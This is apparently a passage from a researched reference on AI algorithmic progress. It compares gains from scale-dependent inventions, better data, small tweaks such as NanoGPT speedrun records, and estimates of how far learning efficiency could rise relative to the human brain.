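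Mixture-of-experts may also belong with the scale-dependent changes. Each layer contains many small "expert" networks, and the model sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Forethought cites two studies that found gains larger than 2×, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰. In both, the advantage grows with compute. The two estimates are too far apart to settle the size of the gain, but if either is right, Gundlach and colleagues underestimated how much of past progress depended on scale.

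Scale dependence makes a yearly rate of progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each larger than the last but otherwise identical. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow when compared with ordinary Transformers, if mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2× gain. According to Forethought, if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the reconstructed gain would have been about 155× instead of 21,400×.

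### Learning methods since the Transformer

A developer who already uses Transformers and divides compute well can gain only from the other improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tried to estimate their combined gain since 2018. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, relied mainly on results from Gundlach and colleagues. He estimated 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the other components they studied, and another 2× for inventions they didn't study. The total is less than 10×, or around 30% a year.

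Byrnes put several kinds of progress in separate categories, one of which is changes that let models handle long texts. A Transformer has to store information about every earlier token, so long texts can exhaust a chip's memory. Newer forms of attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer use earlier tokens, compress this information. Byrnes thinks these changes are probably very important, but he could not quantify them.

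Another category, tuning a program for particular hardware, can make training faster and cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so it does not count as a saving in FLOP. Its gains are also limited, because chip utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, cannot pass 100%, and numbers cannot be shorter than one bit. One reader of Byrnes's post collected published utilisation figures: 30% for a 2019 run on a single chip, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 55% for a run on 12,000 chips in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Raising utilisation could make a run at 40% at most 2.5 times faster.

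Utilisation has changed little because developers keep moving to larger clusters, where chips spend more time waiting for data from one another. Engineers may do a lot of work just to restore utilisation to its previous level. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts this work as algorithmic progress. If so, multiplying Amodei's figure by the growth in compute would count part of the gain twice.

Byrnes rewrote the post after readers objected. In the first version, he estimated a gain of only 3× to 5× from learning methods since the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and up to 20× from hardware tuning. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Hans Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, an optimiser that the reader credited with a gain of about 2×. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning methods to 10× and stopped giving 20× as a general figure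 for hardware tuning. Gundlach replied that the study covered only 2012 to mid-2023, so most of the missing techniques were outside its scope. Another reader pointed out that tests on tiny models could miss much of the benefit of techniques designed for large ones, which would make even the revised estimate too low.

Byrnes checked his numbers against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, for about $43,000. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a model that scores slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight newer chips, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from hardware tuning and 8× from better data.

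This shows that Karpathy's account could be right, but it is weak evidence for it, because he chose the four factors to fit the total. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations, and their combined 40× works out to about 1.7× a year. In March 2026, after Karpathy's report, a switch to a different training dataset helped cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, which supports giving data a large share of the gains.

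### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains people credit to algorithms, because compute does not explain them, come from better data. He compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a model from 2025. Their architectures and training methods are nearly identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 trained on more text, much of it synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test.

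Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child coached for an exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't test. The multiplier from better data therefore depends unusually heavily on the test used to measure it.

Millidge also points to what companies spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers as far as he could tell. That spending suggests developers find the data valuable, but it does not show how much compute the data saves. Millidge says his case rests on experience in the field, and he proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

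Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind from 2026. It combined seven model recipes with seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

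Multiplying the two gains would give 44×, but the researchers measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the separate multipliers overstated the changes' combined effect. Data still contributed much more than model design in this test, which is the best direct support for Millidge's view.

The result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little room for knowledge, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from good and bad text alike. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times. Forethought cites a paper that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The experiment also understates the value of new model designs that mainly make large training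 runs possible, by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory.

One reader of Byrnes's post cited an older model as evidence that algorithms matter. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of their compute, and neither family trained on the outputs of other models. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. No one has separated the effects of algorithms and data here, but Gopher's advantage counts against the view that efficiency depends mainly on when a model was built.

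Filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far, and most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were selected from the same store of web pages. Researchers can pay human experts to write new material. Synthetic data has no obvious limit on quantity, but the experiment did not test how well it works.

The larger model limits how much distillation can improve a smaller one. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of ability, since each improvement in the largest models gives developers a better teacher for small ones. A reader objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small and large models improve at the same rate. Both can be right, because if distillation always made a small model as good as a conventional one ten times its size, its multiplier would stay at 10, but the model needed for any fixed task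 would keep shrinking as the teachers got better. That shrinking would stop if the largest models stopped improving.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, among models scoring at least 15% on a benchmark, Nvidia's Minitron 4B used about 50 times less compute than Google's earlier Flan-UL2. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and distilling the larger model's knowledge into it, and the comparison leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Among the highest-scoring models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the increase in scale accounted for more than all of the improvement.

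Data and algorithms can't be cleanly separated in reinforcement learning. The tasks and simulated workplaces that developers build for it are data, but they were useless until researchers found a way to train language models on them. The method also needs a capable starting model, because it can only reinforce successes that the model already achieves some of the time. Forethought notes that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and infers that the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale. It has found no formula for that growth, and nobody has established a general limit on the gains.

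### A few large finds, many small ones, or better data

If most past gains came from a few scale-dependent inventions, the yearly trend is a poor guide to future gains. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM will keep growing with compute, but the field has already made that switch, and further gains of that size would need a design that improves even faster with compute. Such a design could look unimpressive at small scale. By the fitted curves, the Transformer would have had no advantage over the LSTM at about 10¹³ FLOP. Forethought argues that larger experiments make these inventions easier to spot and may open up new ones, so past discoveries are weak evidence of how many remain.

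The best record of small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, with an average improvement of less than 5% per record. Changes that METR classed as shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, multiplied the training speed by about 21. Deeper ideas multiplied it by a further 1.5, although one of them, Muon, was later used in large commercial models.

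Much of this gain came from existing techniques. Those taken directly from papers and software gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing work gave 3×, and ideas invented during the contest gave 1.6×. Some changes made better use of the chips without reducing FLOP. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the contest that compute efficiency improved about 1.6× a year with the data and model size fixed. Seven years at that rate would give about 27×, well above the 5× that Byrnes assigned to learning methods in nanochat. However, contestants can tune everything to one target, and some of their tricks may not work on larger models.

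If progress comes mainly from many small improvements, its pace depends on how much work each one takes. METR (2026) later estimated that another 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If that price stayed constant, a further tenfold gain would cost about $580,000, which is little for a large company. The price would probably rise as contestants used up the easier ideas, and improvements to a frontier model cost far more to test.

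Better data could keep raising efficiency with no new architecture and no larger training runs. Ho, writing in early 2026, points out that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits this explanation better than scale dependence. The main uncertainty is the supply of data, since collecting examples of every kind of job could take years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this problem in detail and concludes that data shortages would slow progress by AI systems that improve themselves, but would probably not stop it from accelerating.

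## What the human brain suggests about the room left

Past gains cannot show how many more remain, but the human brain gives some evidence. It is a physical system that learns to do science, engineering and much else. If it does so with less computation than AI systems use in training, a more efficient way of learning must exist, even if no one knows how to build it.

Estimating the difference requires comparing the computation a brain does over years of learning with the training compute of an equally able AI system. The result can only be rough, because the estimate for the brain is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and no AI system has the same mix of abilities as a person.

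### How much computation the brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

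Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives perhaps 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, since the brain's energy supply could not sustain much more. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer could imitate that with one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike, to cover details such as how the effect changes over the following milliseconds.

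synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP per second

The low figures give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second, and the high ones give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that this range also covers learning, in which synapses change strength. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and a simple model of one takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second, so modelling them all would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about a million per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range. However, some recent neural-network models of single neurons take between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If every neuron needed such a model, the total would be 10¹⁸ to 10²¹.

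Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job engineers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a billion calculations per second could do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He scaled this up to 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

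Neuroscientists have no consensus on any of these figures. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. He thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith's figure is an amount of compute that would probably be enough, and it may be far above the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

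### A lifetime of learning and a training run

A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain's computation over that time comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Chinchilla took about 60% as much compute, but the model could not do most of the intellectual work that an educated 32-year-old can. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the training methods of 2022 were well short of the best possible.

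In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Houlden compared the lifetime figure with the compute needed to train an AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company. They assumed that this training would take 10²⁸ FLOP, which would make human learning 10,000 times (4 OOMs) more efficient. They gave a range of 2 to 6 OOMs because both the brain's computation and the AI's training compute are uncertain.

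The estimated gap depends on how much compute the training run is assumed to use. Five months earlier, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compared the same lifetime figure with a projected GPT-6 trained on 10²⁹ FLOP and got a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. Neither training figure was measured. If an AI that can automate research needs less training compute than these figures, the gap will be smaller.

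Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which allows a comparison with existing systems. The gaps in the table's middle column come from simple arithmetic on that disclosure and Carlsmith's range, not from an estimate published by Anthropic, Carlsmith or Forethought.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Gap to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Gap to a run of 10²⁸ FLOP |
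|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | none | 2 OOMs |

With Carlsmith's central estimate, the gap for these Claude models is at most 2 orders of magnitude, since they took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the top of his range there is no gap, so the brain would give no evidence that learning can be more efficient than it is in these models.

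The comparison is imperfect because the models and the person aren't equally able. Davidson and Houlden's imagined AI matches human researchers by definition, but a Claude model does some things better than any person and others worse than most professionals. Suppose current methods would need 100 times more compute to produce a model that could do everything a particular engineer does. The gap for that engineer's abilities would then be up to 4 OOMs instead of 2. For abilities in which the model already surpasses the engineer, the gap would be smaller than 2 OOMs and might not exist. Any compute hidden by distillation would make the true gap larger.

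The compute needed to run a model also matters. Forethought assumed that the future AI would do as much useful work per unit of running compute as a human expert. Chinchilla would have to write about 7,000 tokens a second to use the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so models like it may need much less computation than a brain to produce a page of text. Part of the training gap may exist because developers use extra compute in training so that their models need less to run.

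### Words heard and tokens read

The gap in data is larger than the gap in compute. A child in the United States has typically heard fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens, which is about 150,000 times as much, or 5 OOMs. The ratio is a little lower in words because many words take more than one token.

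The two gaps shouldn't be added together, because training compute is roughly 6ND, which already includes the number of tokens, D. The other factor, N, is the size of the network, and the brain is far larger than today's models. Forethought treats each synapse as a parameter and counts one piece of experience per second, which gives the brain 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points. That is 100,000 parameters for every data point, while Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. The brain may therefore learn from few examples partly by doing a lot of computation on each one.

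The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning design in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Wilcox and colleagues found that some of the best entries scored only a few percentage points below people on tests of whether sentences are grammatical.

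The usual test in this field is narrow, however. It presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. People can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed studies from the contest and related research, and concluded that models trained on realistic amounts of child-oriented text generally remain below human level on syntax. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models with so little training text could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, something large models do easily.

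Most entrants also train on the same text several times. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words in total, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers originally argued that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for treating this like repeated training. From the third round, the organisers limited models in the main track to a billion words of training, counting repeats, partly because extra passes had raised scores in 2024 and favoured teams with more compute.

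The training text also differs from a child's experience. Only about 10% of the words used by the second round's winner came from speech directed at children. The early results covered only English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for the 2026 round that adds Dutch and Chinese under similar word limits.

### Using more compute to learn from less text

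Developers have a practical reason to want models that learn from less text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The simplest response is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating text for up to four passes was nearly as good as using new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

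Kim and colleagues studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With standard methods, the model eventually overfitted: it learned peculiarities of its training text and became worse at predicting new text. They reduced overfitting by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, which worked best at about 30 times its usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

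They estimated, by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, that this approach could match standard training with 5.17 times less text. The largest ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a 3.75-fold reduction. Distilling an ensemble of eight smaller models into a single one kept 83% of the improvement, so the finished model need not take much compute to run.

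In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which is about the number of words a child hears. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, and trained each new copy partly on the predictions of the one before. A weighted average of the copies predicted text as well as a baseline method would with 12.9 times as much data.

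This took 960 passes over the text. A model of the same size making one pass over 12.9 times as much text would use the compute of 12.9 passes, so the data-efficient method used at least 74 times as much compute for the same result. Improving data efficiency can therefore greatly reduce compute efficiency. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the saving in data only from about 12 times to 12.9.

A factor of 12.9 is just over 1 OOM, while the gap between a child and Chinchilla is 4 OOMs, and the gap to Llama 3 is 5. The resulting system was trained on about as many words as a child encounters, but its general ability was still nowhere near a child's. It answered only 49% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly offer four choices.

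New designs may do better. A recursive Transformer runs through the same layers several times, which adds compute without adding parameters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that this design gained from extra compute with both 10 million and 100 million words of training data, where ordinary Transformers often got worse as they grew. Another approach is to have a model rewrite the available text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues improved data efficiency by 1.48 times with 32 rewritten versions of each document, and by 1.8 times when they inserted explanations linking one part of a document to the next. The existing Llama model they used to write these additions had already been trained on far more text than the experiment's 200 million tokens.

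These experiments show that standard training wastes much of the information in its text when text is scarce, but none of them tests whether a learner can match the brain in both data and compute at once. Kim and colleagues' fitted trends suggest that their saving would persist with larger datasets, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

### Objections to the comparison

Evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves this out because it counts only one person's lifetime. If evolution did most of the learning, the figure is far too low.

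Forethought points out that any information the brain inherits from evolution has to fit in the genome, which it puts at no more than about 10⁹ bits. The raw sequence, at two bits for each of 3 billion letters, comes to about 6 × 10⁹ bits, though much of it is repetitive or has no known function. Even if each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stored a single bit, the genome could directly specify only a tiny fraction of them, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

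But a small amount of information can matter a great deal. The program that trains a language model is also short compared with the finished model, and a better program can save a lot of compute. The genome might encode an excellent learning algorithm and useful starting assumptions about the world. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have inborn constraints on grammar, because what they hear fits many grammars, yet they reliably learn the right one. If he is right, children need fewer words partly because of what they inherit. BabyLM models have no obvious constraints of this kind, so their near-human scores on some tests are evidence against his argument, though their repeated passes over the training text weaken that evidence.

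The evolution objection therefore makes it less clear how hard the brain's method would be to find, but it does much less to show that no such method exists. Training figures for AI systems also leave out the experiments that laboratories run to find better algorithms. Once someone has found a good algorithm, each later training run can use it without repeating the search.

It is also unclear whether the brain's operations can be converted into FLOP at all. Carlsmith's main calculation counts no FLOP for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Some simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. At 1 FLOP per update, a lifetime would come to between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the gap for the Claude models would disappear. Carlsmith regards skipping the idle synapses as an engineering problem, and some newer chips similarly aim to skip multiplications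 by zero. Memory is another difficulty. The brain stores information where it computes, while chips have to move data between memory and processors, so a brain-like program might run slowly even if its FLOP count were low.

Word counts also leave out most of what a child takes in. Children see, touch and move things while they hear people talk about them, and they can ask questions. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. The gap of 5 OOMs in words therefore overstates the difference in total data. But children born blind learn to speak fluently, so vision cannot be essential for learning a language from so few words. Wilcox and colleagues note that language models also have an advantage, because their text is already divided into meaningful units, while children hear continuous sound.

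The BabyLM organisers have tried adding images, with little success. No entry beat their baselines for combined text and images in 2024, and Charpentier and colleagues found a year later that such models were still hard to train. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so these results are weak evidence about how much the senses help. The comparison of compute already accounts for the senses, because Carlsmith's estimate covers the whole brain, including the parts that handle vision and movement.

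The difference in breadth is harder to account for. A large language model learns dozens of languages, many programming languages and the basics of most professions, far more than any person does. Some of its training compute goes to knowledge that a human expert lacks. Removing the 17% of Llama 3's training text that was code would hardly change the gap in data. But if a model could match one person's abilities with 1% of the text and no more parameters, its training compute would fall by at least 2 OOMs, enough to close the whole gap in compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

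No one has shown that such a narrow model would work, and what a model learns in one field may help it in others. People also spend most of their waking hours on things unrelated to their profession, so some of the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP goes to breadth too. Still, a gap of 2 OOMs is small enough that a difference in breadth, or an error in Carlsmith's estimate, could explain all of it. Forethought's gap of 4 OOMs would be much harder to explain this way, but it depends on the assumption that training an AI researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP.

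## Estimates of how many orders of magnitude remain

Algorithms could improve beyond the brain's efficiency, because people learn under handicaps that an AI system could avoid. For example, people get only a few decades of experience, much of it irrelevant to their work. In the most detailed published estimate of this further improvement, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought put the effective limit 4 to 10 OOMs above human learning. They add the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between AI training and human learning, for a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

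The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom. The total counts from a future AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Davidson and Houlden also give a variant that starts from the AI systems of 2025. It adds 3 OOMs for the progress they expect before such an AI exists, which makes the range 9 to 19 OOMs.

### Seven improvements on human learning

Davidson and Houlden guess how much each of seven improvements could multiply the efficiency of human learning.

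| Improvement | Multiplier | OOMs | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the network's size | 10–100,000× | 1–5 | Chinchilla scaling law |
| More time on relevant material | 3–10× | 0.5–1 | Hours in a day |
| Better learning material | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 | Judgement |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3–100× | 0.5–2 | Judgement |
| Going beyond the variation between people | 3–10× | 0.5–1 | Rough calculation from IQ |
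| Better learning rules | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 | Judgement |
| Better coordination | 3–10× | 0.5–1 | Judgement |
| All seven | | 4–14 | |

The largest entry comes from the brain's shortage of data. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain has far too little experience for its number of synapses, so a smaller network with much longer experience might learn as much with far less computation. Animals can't do this because they would have to live for thousands of years.

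People also spend little of their time on what matters for their work. A machine-learning expert studies relevant material for at most eight hours a day, and an AI could do so for 24, so the low estimate is a factor of 3. Counting the time the expert spent on subjects such as poetry and history could raise it to 10. The material could improve too. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher who has prepared carefully, and AI systems could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of skills that no human has.

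The brain's biology restricts how it can learn. Its signals travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts only to what happens nearby. The standard training method for neural networks, by contrast, calculates how every parameter affects the final error. A Transformer also applies the same parameters at every position in a text, which a brain cannot do. But chips have constraints too, especially on moving data to and from memory, and evolution shaped the brain's hardware and software to suit each other.

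Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best mutations that vary between people, and making more changes of the same kind, could raise human intelligence by over 100 IQ points. They roughly equate doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning with a gain of about 30 points, so 100 points would be equivalent to 2^(100/30), or about 10 times the computation.

Better learning rules might exist because evolution searches blindly and can leave poor designs in place. For example, one of the giraffe's nerves runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The genome also limits the length of the brain's learning program, while AI systems could write much longer programs or put some knowledge directly into them. Copies of an AI could also coordinate by exchanging their internal states as numbers, whereas people have to use language.

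Multiplying the seven low figures gives about 7,000, or just under 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Multiplying the seven high figures gives 9 × 10¹³, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 OOMs.

They did not calculate the size of that cut. The first version of the paper mistakenly gave the upper total as 12 and also cut it to 10. When a reader pointed out that the figures added up to 14, Davidson corrected the sum but kept the 10. The upper limit is therefore a judgement about what seems believable and depends little on the list.

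### Applying the Chinchilla rule to a brain

The shortage of data is the only item on the list whose estimate was calculated from a fitted scaling law. Reading the saving off a chart based on the Chinchilla paper gave slightly more than 5 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped correct the Chinchilla constants, then wrote code to calculate it properly and got 4.5.

The corrected formula from the start of this reference gives a similar answer. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 10⁹ tokens would use 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and nearly all of its avoidable loss would come from the shortage of data. A network with 300 million parameters could reach the same loss by training on 7 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 50,000 times less.

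This answer also shows a problem with the comparison, because the smaller network would have about a fifth as many parameters as GPT-2, which could not hold a sensible conversation, let alone do research. People can do both, so the brain must learn far more from each second of experience than a Transformer learns from each token. The Chinchilla law with its published constants therefore does not describe the brain, and nobody has measured a law that does.

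The size of the saving depends heavily on that unknown law. If a second of experience taught the brain as much as 1,000 tokens teach a language model, for the same computation, the formula would give a saving of about 50 times instead of 50,000. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may have a completely different ideal balance between size and data, and they allow for this with their low figure of 10. Their high figure of 100,000 is believable only if the brain follows a law very close to Chinchilla's.

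The qualitative argument is stronger than the calculation. An animal has to learn within its lifetime, so there was selection pressure for brains that learn quickly, even if they need extra computation. Mandal and colleagues' language-model experiment made the same tradeoff, with a system that needed 12.9 times less text but used at least 74 times as much compute. A learner with plenty of data could avoid that extra compute, which was nearly 2 OOMs in the experiment.

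### Evidence for the other factors

The figure for study time is based on the hours in a day, but it assumes that the rest of a person's life contributes nothing to their work. Researchers also need language, common sense and the ability to work with other people, much of which they learn outside their studies. If an AI needs the same background, narrowing its training data would save less than the estimate assumes.

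The closest measurement for better learning material is the experiment in which replacing web text from 2019 with text from 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12. A gain of 3× looks modest next to that, though the experiment concerned small language models, not people. A gain of 300× has no such precedent. Some of it would also come from uncounted compute, as with distillation, because demonstrations of superhuman skill have to come from a system that already has the skill, and the figure would leave out the compute used to build that system.

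The calculation from IQ extends far beyond any data. IQ scores rank people against each other, and with the usual standard deviation of 15, someone 100 points above average would be rarer than one in ten billion. Nobody can check what such a person could do, or whether each doubling of computation would still add 30 points.

Davidson based his estimates of other gains beyond the brain's level on interviews. He asked various people how learning could become more efficient than the brain and to guess how large the gains would be, then had others review the results. In the discussion on Forethought's page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, he explained that "better learning rules" stands for all other possible improvements and called his figure for it especially ungrounded. He had added it after a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist.

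Coordination doesn't really belong in a total for training efficiency, because it would make a team of trained systems more productive without reducing the compute needed to train any one of them to a given level. Leaving it out lowers the total by 0.5 to 1 OOM.

### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the factors assumes that each improvement gives its full benefit regardless of the others, but several appear to overlap. For example, choosing relevant material is one way of improving the material. The genes that help some people learn more easily must do so by changing something about the brain, such as its learning rules or physical constraints, which are both listed as separate factors.

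Measurements on language models suggest how much overlap between the factors could reduce the total. In the test of newer data and newer model recipes, the separate gains implied a combined saving of 44×, but the measured saving was about 15×, or 72% as many OOMs. If the seven factors overlapped to the same degree, their total would fall from 4–14 OOMs to about 3–10. When Gundlach and colleagues restored four older components at once, the combined effect had only 23% as many OOMs as the separate results implied. That proportion would reduce the total to about 1–3 OOMs.

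Neither test involved anything like redesigning a brain, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that cutting the top of the range from 14 to 10 is a moderate allowance for overlap. Overlap would also lower the bottom of it, which Davidson and Houlden left at 4.

The estimate also has a statistical problem, because the total reaches 14 OOMs only if all seven factors are at their highest values, and 4 only if all are at their lowest. If each factor were equally likely to fall anywhere within its range of OOMs, independently of the others, the total would average 9 OOMs. It would have a 90% chance of falling between 6.7 and 11.3, and about a 25% chance of exceeding 10.

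That calculation probably understates the uncertainty, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. The same two authors chose all seven ranges, and if they were too cautious about one, they may have been too cautious about the others. Errors in the same direction make the extremes more likely than independent errors would.

### More ability or less compute

Davidson and Houlden mean their total to describe how much more capable an AI could be for the same amount of compute. They assume that the first AI able to replace AI researchers takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. If training then became a further 16 orders of magnitude more efficient, the same 10²⁸ FLOP would produce an AI as capable as one trained with 10⁴⁴ FLOP using the earlier methods.

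The total makes much less sense as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability. Sixteen OOMs below 10²⁸ is 10¹² FLOP, roughly what Chinchilla uses to generate seven tokens. No one could train a human-level researcher with that little, and Davidson and Houlden agree that the limit on reducing compute could be much closer. Yet their calculation for the shortage of data, their largest item, measures a fall in compute at a fixed loss. The two kinds of gain are the same size only if the old and new methods have parallel curves on a graph of ability against compute.

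Gains in ability this large would also be hard to observe in next-token prediction. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would have a loss within about 0.03 of the irreducible level, so even unlimited effective compute could lower it only by that amount. The estimate therefore assumes, as Davidson and Houlden state, that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving abilities as much as it has in recent years.

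### The dispute over the evidence

The reader who corrected the addition also wanted a higher upper limit. Fourteen OOMs did not seem extreme to them for the limits of arbitrarily advanced technology, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson liked the example but replied that transistors started far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this part of the estimate starts at the level of the brain. He still called a maximum of 16 OOMs above the brain reasonable, though it seemed too high to him. With that figure, adding the gap between AI training and human learning would raise the overall maximum to 22 OOMs.

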